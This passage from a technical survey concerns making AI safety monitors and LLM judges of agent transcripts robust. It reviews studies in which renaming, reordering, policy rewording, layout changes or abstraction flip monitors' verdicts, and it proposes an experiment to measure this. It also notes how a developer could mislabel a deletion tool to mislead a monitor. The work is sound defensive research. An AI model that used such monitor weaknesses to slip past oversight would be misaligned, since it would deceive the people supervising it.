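When a model can read a description of each tool, an engineer can make the names useless during training. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, did this with models that choose which tool to call and fill in its arguments. They call the method function masking. In a share of the training examples, it changes the list of available tools as follows:

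- A random string replaces each tool's name.
- Random strings also replace the names of the parameters.
- Each parameter gets a random default value, which the method adds to its description.
- The correct answer changes to match the new names.

For example, read_file might become qz81 and its "path" parameter might become m4t. The tool is still described as returning a file's contents. Because the strings are random, the model can't memorize them and has to choose tools by their descriptions.

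To see how much an existing model relied on names, the researchers masked the names in Seal-Tools, a tool-use benchmark. The accuracy of xLAM-1B-fc, which was trained for tool use with ordinary names, fell sharply even though the descriptions contained all the information it needed. The Hammer model's accuracy fell much less.

The effect on ordinary tests is harder to isolate. The closest comparison is between two models that started from similar versions of DeepSeek-Coder and learned from the same 60,000 examples. Over five tests with ordinary names, the model with Hammer's training had an average F1 score of 74.9 for complete calls, compared with 67.7 for xLAM-7B-fc. But Hammer's training also included 7,500 examples in which no available tool was suitable and the right answer was to call nothing.

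The researchers added those examples because training on tool selection had made the models worse at recognizing when no tool fits. They created them by removing the correct tool from the list and changing the label to an empty answer. Too many of these examples made the models worse at calling tools. In their experiments, the best overall results came when these made up about 10 percent of the examples. A monitor's training set needs a similar balance between edits that keep the verdict and edits that change it.

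In another experiment, Lin, Wen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Seal-Tools with different shares of masked examples. Masking a large share slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank, a different test. This supports the view that models trained on random names learn something more general than the strings themselves, although both tests involve choosing a tool from a description.

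*ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a task closer to monitoring. The ToolPRM model scores each decision within a tool call, first the choice of tool and then each argument. A second model proposes several ways to continue the call, and a search keeps the highest-scoring ones. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the finished calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

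| Type of task | No ToolPRM | ToolPRM trained without masking | ToolPRM trained with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool available, one call | 74.67 | 78.08 | 78.42 |
| Several tools, one call | 92.00 | 91.50 | 92.00 |
| One tool, several calls | 84.50 | 86.50 | 87.50 |
| Several tools, several calls | 80.00 | 83.50 | 84.50 |
| Average | 82.79 | 84.90 | 85.61 |

Masking added 0.71 points, about a quarter of ToolPRM's total gain. The improvement appears in all four types of task, but it is small, and ToolPRM doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Masking also made the training set four to five times larger, so the extra examples may explain part of the improvement. The test uses ordinary tool names, so it shows that masking did no harm with those names but doesn't measure how often renaming would change a score.

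A monitor trained this way could handle a new spelling such as fs.read without a lookup table, as long as its input included an accurate description of the tool. An agent's developer can describe a deletion tool as a cleanup tool as easily as misname it, so the descriptions should come from a register that the operator controls.

### Rewarding a judge for consistent choices

In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built consistency into the training of judges that choose the better of two responses to a question. A consistent judge chooses the same response when their order is swapped.

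They started from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same prompt several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. This comparison fails for a judge that always picks the first response. Its answers to a prompt are all correct if the better response comes first and all wrong if it comes second. Either way, the rewards are equal, so no answer is above average and the judge learns nothing.

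The first change is to compute the average over both orders together. The correct answers from one order are then above average and the wrong answers from the other are below it, so training pushes the judge away from its habit. The second change is a consistency reward. An answer gains *λ* if the matching answer in the other order picks the same response, and loses *λ* if it doesn't. Leaving out small rewards for format and length, the total for one answer is:

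| Answer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and consistent with the other order | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, but inconsistent | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, but consistent | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and inconsistent | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

When *λ* is 2, a judge gets a higher reward for choosing the wrong answer in both orders than for choosing the right answer in one order and contradicting it in the other. The researchers set *λ* to 1. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, raising *λ* from 0.5 to 2 increased the share of consistent choices from 86.4 to 88.6 percent but lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 76.5 percent.

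The next table shows the percentage of pairs for which Llama 3.1 8B made the same choice in both orders. The flip rate is 100 minus this percentage.

| Version | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers at once | 25.2 | 34.8 | 22.6 | 31.5 |
| Untrained, reasons first | 68.2 | 48.5 | 61.3 | 76.2 |
| GRPO, each order treated separately | 80.6 | 56.1 | 85.1 | 76.9 |
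| GRPO with both changes | 88.0 | 58.3 | 87.2 | 82.7 |

Zheng and colleagues report their gains relative to the best of five other methods, including ordinary GRPO. The gap between the first and last rows is much larger, partly because the trained judge in the last row reasons before it answers. Reasoning alone accounts for more than half of that gap on all four tests. The changes specific to their method added 2 to 7 points over ordinary GRPO. An operator whose monitor answers without reasoning first should therefore try letting it reason before paying for training.

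The gain was smaller for a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench, it was consistent in 83.4 percent of cases before training, 90.6 percent after ordinary GRPO and 91.6 percent after GRPO with both changes. On JudgeBench, the two changes raised its consistency by 1 point over ordinary GRPO but lowered its accuracy from 61.4 to 59.4 percent.

The researchers also tested the trained Llama judge on two edits that had appeared only together in training, where swapping the responses changed both their positions and the letters attached to them. One test changed only the letters. The other swapped the responses' positions but kept each response's letter.

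| Edit | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places and letters, as in training | 88.0 | 58.3 | 87.2 | 82.7 |
| Letters only | 92.2 | 79.0 | 62.8 | 87.5 |
| Places only | 85.1 | 45.5 | 66.9 | 82.0 |

On MT-Bench and RewardBench, consistency was about as high for the new edits as for the training edit. On PreferenceBench, it was more than 20 points lower for the new edits, although each is only half of the training edit. These figures cover only the trained judge, so they don't show how much training improved its consistency on each edit.

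The method requires a fixed set of possible answers, so it suits a transcript monitor, which has only two possible verdicts. The group would contain versions of one transcript with names changed or steps put in another admissible order. A few versions may be enough. For multiple-choice questions, Zheng and colleagues trained on five of the 24 possible orders. Using all 24 raised one accuracy score from 75 to 77 percent but took nearly five times as much computation.

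### Training one model to reproduce a vote

Liusie and colleagues used voting only during training. They ran a large teacher model on every order of the options, then trained a smaller student, which sees one order at a time, to match the average of the teacher's probabilities. If a teacher scores Ana's transcript 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 in its four admissible orders, the student's target is 0.75 for all four. This is augmentation with a soft label, and nobody has to label the transcripts because the target comes from the teacher.

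The method worked well when the students compared two summaries of an article. The researchers measured sensitivity to order as the average probability that moves between answers when the order changes. For judgements of coherence, this sensitivity fell from 0.42 in the teacher to 0.04 in a student with 330 million parameters. The student was correct 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for a single pass of the teacher and 68.9 percent for the teacher's average over both orders.

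The method mostly failed on RACE++, a set of harder reading questions with four options. The teacher scored 61.2 percent in one pass and 68.3 percent when averaged over all orders. Three of the four students scored about 27 percent, close to guessing, and the best reached 47.9 percent. One of the weak students had a sensitivity of only 0.05, because a model that can't do the task tends not to favor any answer strongly, whatever the order.

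The students did much better on RACE++ when they also received one answer from the teacher, which they could accept or correct. The best of these students reached 68.1 percent, almost the same as the full average. But this method requires running the teacher once on each question. The student's answers also still depended on the order, with a sensitivity of 0.25 compared with the teacher's 0.67.

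Judging a long transcript is probably more like RACE++ than like comparing two summaries, so a very small student may not be enough. An operator could instead train a copy of the monitor to match the original's average output over several orders. The student will also learn any error that the teacher makes in every order. Liusie and colleagues tested students only on the kind of text the students were trained on, so their results don't show how a student trained on coding transcripts would judge customer-service logs.

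### Building invariance to names into the model

Işık and Li avoid the problem of generalization by changing the model itself. Their Symbol-Invariant Transformer makes one parallel copy of the input, called a stream, for each interchangeable name. In each stream, one name gets a special marker and all the others share a second marker. The sentence "ana opened a file that belongs to raj" becomes:

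- for ana, "THIS opened a file that belongs to OTHER";
- for raj, "OTHER opened a file that belongs to THIS".

Swapping the two names produces the same two streams in the opposite order. The model processes all streams with the same weights and combines them by averaging, so their order doesn't matter. Where a name occurs, the model keeps the information from that name's own stream, so it can still tell the names apart. Any consistent renaming therefore changes only the names in the output.

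If an extra file early in a run shifted the numbers of later placeholders, that shift also couldn't change a symbol-invariant monitor's output, because changing FILE_1 to FILE_2 throughout is another renaming.

Işık and Li measure consistency with alpha-covariance. They give the model *n* renamed versions of one problem, change the names in its answers back, and count the distinct answers, *u*. The measure is

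*1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1)*.

Alpha-covariance is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ. It is a poor choice for verdicts. Five names can be rearranged in 120 ways. If a monitor called 60 of those versions safe and 60 unsafe, there would be only two distinct answers, so alpha-covariance would be about 0.99. Flip rates are more informative when there are so few possible outputs.

The researchers tested the model on logic problems, where the task is to find values of the variables that make a formula true. They compared it with an ordinary model and with one trained with random renaming. They used three training sets: an ordinary one, one in which they had renamed the variables so that the names always first appeared in the same order, and one with a tenth of the usual examples.

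| Training set and model | Correct answers (%) | Alpha-covariance with five names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, ordinary model | 95.6 | 76.0 |
| Fixed name order, ordinary model | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| Fixed name order, random renaming | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| Fixed name order, symbol-invariant model | 98.0 | 100 |
| A tenth of the data, ordinary model | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| A tenth of the data, random renaming | 57.5 | 95.1 |
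| A tenth of the data, symbol-invariant model | 70.4 | 100 |

With little data, random renaming made the model more consistent but less accurate, while the built-in method improved both. On a second kind of logic problem, random renaming raised accuracy from 87.5 to 89.5 percent even with little data.

A model can have low alpha-covariance and still answer correctly. GPT-5.2 solved 99.7 percent of the first kind of problem, but its alpha-covariance with five names was only 1 percent. Many formulas have several valid solutions, and it usually found a different one after each renaming. A transcript has only one right verdict, so if a monitor's verdict changes after renaming, at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

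The main obstacle is the number of names, because each one needs its own stream. Ten names raised the time per problem from 3.4 to 5.1 milliseconds, and Işık and Li expect hundreds of names to require too much computation. A long coding transcript can mention hundreds of files. Işık and Li also converted an existing model by retraining it briefly, which let it handle more names but lowered its accuracy on the first kind of problem from 95.6 to 90.6 percent. The models were tiny compared with the language models that operators use as monitors.

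### One standard form or many variants

An engineer building a monitor has to decide whether to train it only on canonical transcripts or on a variety of equivalent ones. The ordinary model trained on the set with a fixed name order failed on more than half of the problems with ordinary names. A normalizer also fixes the order in which names first appear when it numbers placeholders, so a monitor trained only on canonical transcripts could have the same trouble whenever the normalizer misses an alias or a new log format bypasses it.

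Sverdlov and colleagues cite similar findings on SMILES strings, where training on randomized strings often worked better than training on canonical ones. A likely reason is that a model that sees ethanol written as both CCO and OCC can't rely on where the canonical rules put each atom.

An engineer can combine the two approaches by training the monitor on varied transcripts and canonicalizing every transcript before the verdict. Canonicalization still guarantees invariance for the variants the normalizer recognizes, and the training makes the monitor less dependent on the normalizer for the rest. Risse and Böhme similarly note that standardizing identifiers before the model reads the code would directly handle some of their edits.

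### How far training carries over to new edits

The objection that augmentation teaches models to ignore only the edits used in training has good support. In the experiments on security flaws, training on a different edit from the one tested usually made results worse. On PreferenceBench, a judge trained on a combined swap was much less consistent when only half of the swap was applied. Lyle and colleagues found that image networks that had learned to ignore the rotation of digits still reacted to the rotation of clothes.

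The usual reply is that engineers should choose broader or more difficult edits. Risse and Böhme's mixture of nine edits recovered some accuracy on the tenth, and Hammer's random names helped on tests with unfamiliar tools. The evidence for deliberately difficult edits is narrower. According to Risse and Böhme, Henkel and colleagues used a model's gradients to choose new identifiers for the training data, and found that this improved performance on randomly renamed code. Yang and colleagues trained on one method of renaming variables and found an improvement on another. Both studies trained and tested only on renamings, so they don't show that hard renamings prepare a model for reordered steps or paraphrased comments.

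Both positions fit the evidence if training carries over within a kind of edit and only weakly between kinds. New user names probably prepare a monitor for other user names, but the engineer shouldn't expect them to help with a new order of steps. To find out, the engineer can leave one kind of edit out of training and test on it. Here are some hypothetical excess flip rates:

| Edits in training | After renaming | After reordering | After paraphrasing comments |
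|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5% | 9% |
| Renaming | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| Renaming and reordering | 1% | 1% | 8% |

In this case more names would not help, and the engineer should add paraphrased comments to the training set. The engineer would then have to hold out a fourth kind of edit for testing, such as a change of log format. Each round also needs the payroll pairs, because a monitor that had learned to ignore directory names altogether could have low flip rates in every column.

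## Direct tests of models that judge agent transcripts

No one seems to have published how often a monitor changes its verdict when the files in an agent's transcript are consistently renamed or its independent steps are reordered. Bounite and Iklassov came closest to testing order, but they shuffled only the evidence, not the conversation turns. Other researchers have tested transcript judges directly by rewording the policy, hiding and restoring parts of the run, or inserting faults that the judge should notice.

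### Rewording the policy and keeping the transcript fixed

Weng and colleagues gave each judge a transcript and a written safety policy, then changed only the policy. They used 300 transcripts from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, two public collections with human safety labels. Each ASSEBench transcript has one label under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. The researchers called a transcript clear if these labels matched and ambiguous if they differed, and chose 150 of each.

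They rewrote the policy in five ways. The examples below apply their rewrites to a rule from Ana's case, "The agent must not delete logs unless it has verified the archive."

| Rewrite | Example | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Unless the agent has verified the archive, it must not delete logs. | Yes |
| Synonyms | The agent may never erase logs unless it has checked the archive. | Yes |
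| Exception first | The agent may delete logs after verifying the archive. Otherwise it must not delete them. | Yes |
| Weaker wording | The agent should avoid deleting logs unless it has verified the archive. | No, the duty is weaker |
| Safe case first | Deleting logs after verifying the archive is safe. Deleting them without verification is unsafe. | Nearly, but the default shifts |

Three people compared the rewritten policies with the originals on six points: the strength of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default rule, and the level of risk that counts as a violation. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97 percent of the grammar, synonym and exception rewrites passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

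This procedure may still miss some changes in meaning. One of the paper's synonym examples replaces "authorization" with "consent". A manager can authorize the sharing of a customer's address without the customer's consent, so a judge might have a good reason to treat the two policies differently. But for every judge, swapping synonyms produced a lower excess flip rate than moving exceptions, so loose synonyms can't explain most of the flips.

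Each judge read every transcript three times with the original policy and once with each rewrite. The table gives the jitter, then the excess flip rates for the three equivalent rewrites, all in percent.

| Judge | Transcripts | Jitter | Grammar | Synonyms | Exception first | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
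| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

The combined rates for the last three judges are statistically significant. Moving the exceptions changed more verdicts than any other edit for DeepSeek, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, while grammar edits had more effect on Gemini. Moving an exception resembles reordering steps, since both change only where the content appears. But a policy is a short set of instructions that defines the right verdict, while a transcript is a long record of evidence, so we can't infer the effect of swapping s1 and s2 from the 9.1 percent.

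Gemini also returned malformed output for 153 of the rewritten policies. Counting all of these as flips would raise its combined flip rate from 7.6 to 26.6 percent. An operator therefore has to decide in advance how to treat a missing verdict. It counts as "unsafe" in a gate that blocks an action until it gets a verdict, and as "safe" in an alarm that stays silent without one.

To check that the judges were reading the policy, the researchers switched from a strict policy to a lenient one on 200 transcripts per judge. This changed 70.5 percent of DeepSeek's verdicts, 61.5 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's, 59.0 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 35.0 percent of Gemini's and 32.0 percent of Claude Haiku's. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. For every judge, the real change of policy changed several times as many verdicts as meaningless rewrites did, so the figures don't support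 Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to both.

### Which of those flips were mistakes

A flip on an ambiguous transcript might reflect real uncertainty about the verdict. Weng and colleagues therefore counted flips on clear transcripts with equivalent policies, which they called "unreasonable". These flips made up 18 to 43 percent of all flips, depending on the judge.

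That range is hard to interpret without a baseline. If half the transcripts are clear and three of the five rewrites are equivalent, 30 percent of flips will count as unreasonable when flips are spread evenly across the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was 31 percent and its combined excess flip rate was below zero, so its unreasonable flips were probably mostly jitter. The excess flip rate on clear transcripts alone is more informative. It was 2.7 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini, all statistically significant. So these four judges changed some verdicts on clear transcripts because of the wording.

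The baseline also affects each judge's single score, which ranges from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.54, although Sol had fewer excess flips. The difference comes almost entirely from the share of unreasonable flips, which was 18 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. An operator choosing between the two should look at the separate figures.

One of the paper's examples also shows why verdict flips should be reported with accuracy. An agent refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe every time it read the original policy, but safe when the policy's exceptions came first. If the refusal was correct, the flip replaced a wrong verdict with a right one.

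The results also depend on the policy. With a second policy, the combined excess flip rates ranged from 0.5 to 6.1 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest rate to the highest among the four smaller judges. For any two judges, both flipped on fewer than a fifth of the transcripts where at least one did, so an engineer who collects the transcripts that confuse one monitor will miss most of those that confuse another.

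Irrelevant details can also change verdicts. When the researchers added version numbers and review notes to the policy, 2.5 to 10.5 percent of verdicts changed, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". The highest figure was for GPT-5.4-mini, and jitter probably accounts for more than half of it. Transcripts contain similar details, such as run identifiers and timestamps, which a normalizer can remove if the policy doesn't refer to them.

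### Hiding and restoring parts of a run

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, changed the transcript and left the policy alone. They used about 2,200 cases from four collections of agent runs and showed each run to a judge in its original form and in three less detailed forms. Applied to Ana's run, the forms would look like this:

| Form | What the judge sees of s2, s3 and s4 |
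|---|---|
| Original | Each call with its arguments and result |
| Combined tool | One call to a tool that archives logs, and its result |
| Delegation | A request to a second agent, and the answer it returned |
| Shortened history | A marker showing that earlier steps are missing |

The analysis includes only cases that a judge got right in the original form. A judgment counted as lost if the judge gave a wrong verdict or no usable verdict on the less detailed form. The hidden details were then restored and the judge was asked again. The percentages below combine results from seven models and four ways of prompting them.

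| | Combined tool | Delegation | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments lost | 31.0 | 30.9 | 20.3 |
| Lost judgments that came back after restoration | 87.9 | 86.9 | 79.8 |
| Surviving judgments that restoration broke | 5.3 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

The less detailed forms omit evidence, so the first row is not a flip rate for a meaning-preserving change. Without s4, the judge can't determine whether Ana's agent verified the archive before deleting the logs. Declining to answer is then sensible, but it counts as a loss.

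Many of the losses were missing verdicts rather than wrong ones. With combined tools, judges that answered directly lost 16.4 percent of their correct judgments, nearly all to wrong verdicts. Judges that first had to cite their evidence lost 34.5 percent, with 10.6 percent becoming wrong verdicts and 24.0 percent becoming missing ones. Adding a second review of the evidence raised missing verdicts to 39.9 percent and lowered wrong ones to 9.4 percent. These percentages cover slightly different cases because each prompt started with its own set of correct judgments. Still, an operator who can send unclear cases to a person may prefer the prompts with higher loss rates because they produced fewer wrong verdicts.

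The restored transcripts are closer to the question of invariance. They contain everything in the original, arranged differently. If we add the judgments that never came back to those that restoration broke, about 7 to 8 percent of the originally correct judgments were wrong or missing in the restored form. For combined tools, for example, the calculation is

*0.310 × (1 − 0.879) + 0.690 × 0.053 ≈ 0.074*.

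The 7 to 8 percent figure may be the closest available to a flip rate for a harmless change in a transcript's presentation. But the researchers didn't rerun the original transcripts, so we can't subtract the jitter. The judges in the policy experiment, also at temperature zero, had jitter of 0.7 to 6.8 percent, so jitter could explain most of the figure. The figure also leaves out verdicts that went from wrong to right.

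A smaller experiment tested three ways to recover judgments that were lost when the transcript was in a less detailed form: simply asking again, restoring the names and order of the tools without arguments or results, and restoring everything. The table shows the percentage of lost judgments that each method recovered.

| Judge and collection | Ask again | Names and order | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
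| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentProcessBench | 22.5 | 42.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AgentProcessBench | 24.6 | 34.0 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ATBench | 33.1 | 53.9 | 81.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ATBench | 30.2 | 47.2 | 73.6 |

Asking the judge again with no new information recovered between a fifth and a third of the judgments, so some of the losses were random. The gap between the last two columns shows how much the judges relied on arguments and results. A normalizer that reduced Ana's transcript to "list, archive, verify, delete" would keep only the information restored in the middle column.

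A poor judge can also have a low loss rate. On ATBench, Gemma 4 31B lost only 9.2 percent of its correct judgments when it answered directly and the transcript used combined tools. But its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe runs) was 56.4 percent with the original transcripts, and guessing would score 50 percent.

### Replacing the transcript with a ledger

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that deliberately discards some detail. One model read a long transcript and wrote a structured ledger of the relevant facts, and a second model judged only the ledger. The agents in the test managed a user's bank transfers, and the judge gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

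When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens directly, it gave harmful and harmless runs nearly the same average score. With the ledger, the averages differed by more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. Some of this improvement may come from knowing what to look for, because the first model received instructions for the specific kind of violation in each test, while the ordinary monitor received only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour.

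A ledger resembles a canonical form but doesn't guarantee invariance, because a model writes it and could emphasize different facts for Ana's transcript than for Raj's. An operator would have to measure the flip rate of the two models together.

In one violation in the test data, the user asks the agent to pay an address ending in "thompson", and the agent pays one ending in "thompsom". A normalizer that corrected apparent spelling mistakes would erase the violation. A normalizer that replaced each distinct address with its own placeholder would make the violation easier to see, because the request would contain EMAIL_1 and the payment would contain EMAIL_2.

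Yang and colleagues also shuffled tool calls while preserving their dependencies, to stop the monitor from relying on one fixed sequence. They compared harmful runs with harmless ones but did not report whether the monitor scored different orderings of the same run differently. Researchers could check this with little extra work using data built this way.

### Changes of layout and wording

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests judges with harmless and harmful edits. The harmless ones add blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrase the text, or change its length. The software also reruns identical inputs. The experiments used these edits only on single responses and essays, not on agent transcripts.

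The next table covers two collections of responses to dangerous requests. It shows the percentage of scores that matched the expected label, averaged over four judges.

| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Three changes of layout | 50.0, 55.0 and 61.7 | 72.5, 80.0 and 82.5 |
| Paraphrase | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Edit that reverses the right verdict | 63.3 | 50.0 |

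These figures measure accuracy, not flip rates, so a judge that gave the same wrong verdict before and after an edit would still fail the test. Compared with the reruns, which provide a rough baseline, layout changes lowered accuracy by about 7 to 18 points on HarmBench, and paraphrase didn't lower it. On FORTRESS, paraphrase lowered it by 26 points and layout changes by at most 11.

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes to layout hurt judges' performance more than changes to wording, but the FORTRESS results suggest the opposite. The researchers report using only ten responses per test, so one response can move a judge's score by about ten points. These results show only that both kinds of change are worth testing.

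Layout is the easier of the two to fix, since a normalizer can remove extra blank lines and spaces without using a model. It should not change the contents of files and scripts, because indentation affects what a Python program does. If an agent writes a script whose last line deletes a directory, the number of spaces before that line can determine whether the deletion always happens or happens only after a check.

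Some inconsistency comes from the judge model rather than the transcript, so renaming or reordering the steps wouldn't fix it. In early tests on agent runs, the researchers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave an explanation that supported one verdict and a score that supported the other. They replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have this problem.

### Edits that a judge should notice

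Dev and colleagues tested agent transcripts only with edits that change the correct verdict. One model planned the changes, another rewrote the agent's messages, and people reviewed the result. The reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to contain a new violation, but only two of the 16 edited to meet the rules. This suggests that a language model alone can't be trusted to write the violating versions.

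| Judge | Violations recognized, out of 16 | Acceptable runs recognized, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 15 |

Gemini and Claude have the same overall accuracy but opposite weaknesses. These differences amount to three or four transcripts, so a larger test could reverse them.

*trajectory-judge* avoids most of the manual work by using a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles each refund correctly, then a program changes one step and replays the run so that later tool results fit the change. The program introduces six types of fault, including issuing a refund without an eligibility check, which is similar to deleting logs without verifying the archive. The test has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones.

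Because each faulty run has a clean parent, the paper can report paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. This measure uses only the 251 faulty runs whose parents the judges also read, while the other columns in the table cover all 300 faulty and 100 clean runs.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged (%) | Clean runs flagged (%) | Paired discrimination (points) |
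|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and reply | 61.3 | 33.0 | 16.3 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, checks every step | 99.0 | 100 | −1.2 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, checks every step | 85.7 | 0 | 82.9 |
| The same, majority of three runs | 84.3 | 1.0 | 81.3 |

The smaller model's paired discrimination shows that it flagged everything, so it would seem almost perfect in a test that contained only faults. The judge that saw only the request and reply would also seem better than it was in such a test. It flagged 34 to 76 percent of the runs for each of four faults that left the reply unchanged. It couldn't have detected those faults, because its input was identical to the clean run's, and it flagged the clean parents just as often.

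Taking the majority verdict of three runs on the same transcript brought no improvement. Every run used the same order, so this doesn't show whether voting over different orders would help. The first judge's results also changed when the researcher moved to a newer version of the software that runs the model. With the same prompt, it flagged 20 to 26 percent of the faults that left the reply unchanged. Anyone comparing original and renamed transcripts should therefore run both on the same software version.

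All the clean runs follow one fixed sequence, which limits what the test can show about order. The researcher wrote a rule that required that exact sequence of tools. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up an order twice instead of reading the refund policy, and flagged no clean run. But on runs by a real agent, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 that had passed all the other checks. Some of those runs may have skipped a step, and others may have done the steps in a different acceptable order. If all the safe runs in a test set share one order, a monitor that rejects every other order can still get a perfect score.

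*BabelJudge* proposes nine edits, each meant to make a transcript worse: corrupting an argument, substituting a wrong tool, inventing a call, removing a required argument, adding a meaningless one, dropping a step, altering a tool's result, cutting the run off halfway, and repeating steps. Even the tool swap isn't a renaming in our sense, because it replaces the right tool with another of the run's tools. The paper describes these edits but reports no results for them.

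Its only results come from a 7-billion-parameter model that compared pairs of ordinary text responses. When the two responses swapped places, the model made the same choice for 67 percent of the pairs in Hindi and 48 percent in Swahili. These figures measure sensitivity to the order of two responses, which doesn't arise when a monitor reads a single transcript.

The nine edits also need new labels before they can test a safety monitor, because an edit that makes the agent's work worse doesn't always make it unsafe. Cutting Ana's transcript off halfway leaves the job unfinished but also removes the deletion, so the correct verdict is still "safe". Dropping s4 changes the correct verdict to "unsafe", because the agent then deletes logs without checking the archive.

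A harmful twin can also differ in what the agent saw while the action stays the same. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) freezes a run just before a point where agents tend to make something up, prompts a model for the next action, and has a judge assess that action in context. In one case, an agent tries to switch a chat from Mike to Mark, but the switch fails and the agent sends Mike a message that contains Mark's password. In the safe twin, the switch would have worked and the final action could be the same, so a monitor can separate the two only by connecting the message to the earlier screen. The benchmark uses its judge to compare agents, but its frozen runs would also suit a test of monitors.

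### An experiment on renaming and reordering

An experiment to fill the gap could start with 500 safe transcripts from several kinds of agent, each with at least two steps that can change places. An editor then makes one harmful twin of each. In half of the twins a single argument changes, as in the payroll variant, and in the other half a step moves to a place where it breaks the rules, as in early deletion. Every safe run and every twin gets four versions:

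| Version | Safe run | Harmful twin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ana's agent deletes the billing logs after verifying the archive | The agent deletes the payroll logs, or deletes the billing logs before verifying the archive |
| Renamed | Raj replaces Ana everywhere, and fs.read replaces read_file | The same replacements |
| Reordered | s2 comes before s1 | The same swap |
| Both | Both changes | Both changes |

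The new names should be ordinary, so that the experiment measures sensitivity to names and not to artificial labels. A separate version can use placeholders. The early-deletion twins are especially important for the reordering test because they show whether a monitor can ignore a harmless reordering but still detect a harmful one.

Three people who don't know which edit was made should confirm the right verdict for every version, as in the certification of the rewritten policies. If they disagree about a transcript, the experimenter should replace it. A program can check the mechanical part of each edit, such as whether each new name replaced every mention of the old one and whether every step still comes after the steps it depends on.

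The monitor reads each version three times, with the same prompt, model, software and threshold. With eight versions of each transcript, this takes 12,000 passes per monitor. The experimenter should send the versions in mixed order, since otherwise an unannounced change to the model partway through might affect only the renamed copies.

Rerunning every version, not just the original, makes it possible to subtract the average jitter of the two versions being compared. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for agents, including after renaming variables and functions in a program. It compares differences between the two sets of runs with differences within each set. For yes-or-no verdicts, when the test is simply whether two outputs match, the paper's measure becomes *2(p − q)²*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of an "unsafe" verdict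 before and after the edit. This is twice the corrected excess flip rate, so it also avoids the blind spot at *p* = 0.5.

The number of transcripts depends on how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect. Let *p₀* be the jitter and *δ* the smallest excess flip rate of interest. For a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, Weng and colleagues use

*n ≥ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √((p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ)))² / δ²*.

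| Excess flip rate to detect, with 5% jitter | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 185 |
| 3 points | 477 |
| 1 point | About 3,900 |

The formula ignores sampling error in the measured jitter, which raises the number of transcripts needed. It also ignores that the transcripts with the most jitter tend to be the ones that flip, which lowers the number. A pilot run would show which effect is larger. Five hundred transcripts should be about enough to find a difference of 3 points, but a null result would not rule out a difference of 1 point. If the monitor returns scores, the experimenter should compare those too, because a consistent shift of 0.02 can show up in the scores long before it changes enough verdicts to detect.

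The analysis should group all versions of the same transcript, because treating the 4,000 versions as independent cases would make the results look more certain than they are.

The same transcripts can also test the remedies. Here are hypothetical results for one monitor, in percent:

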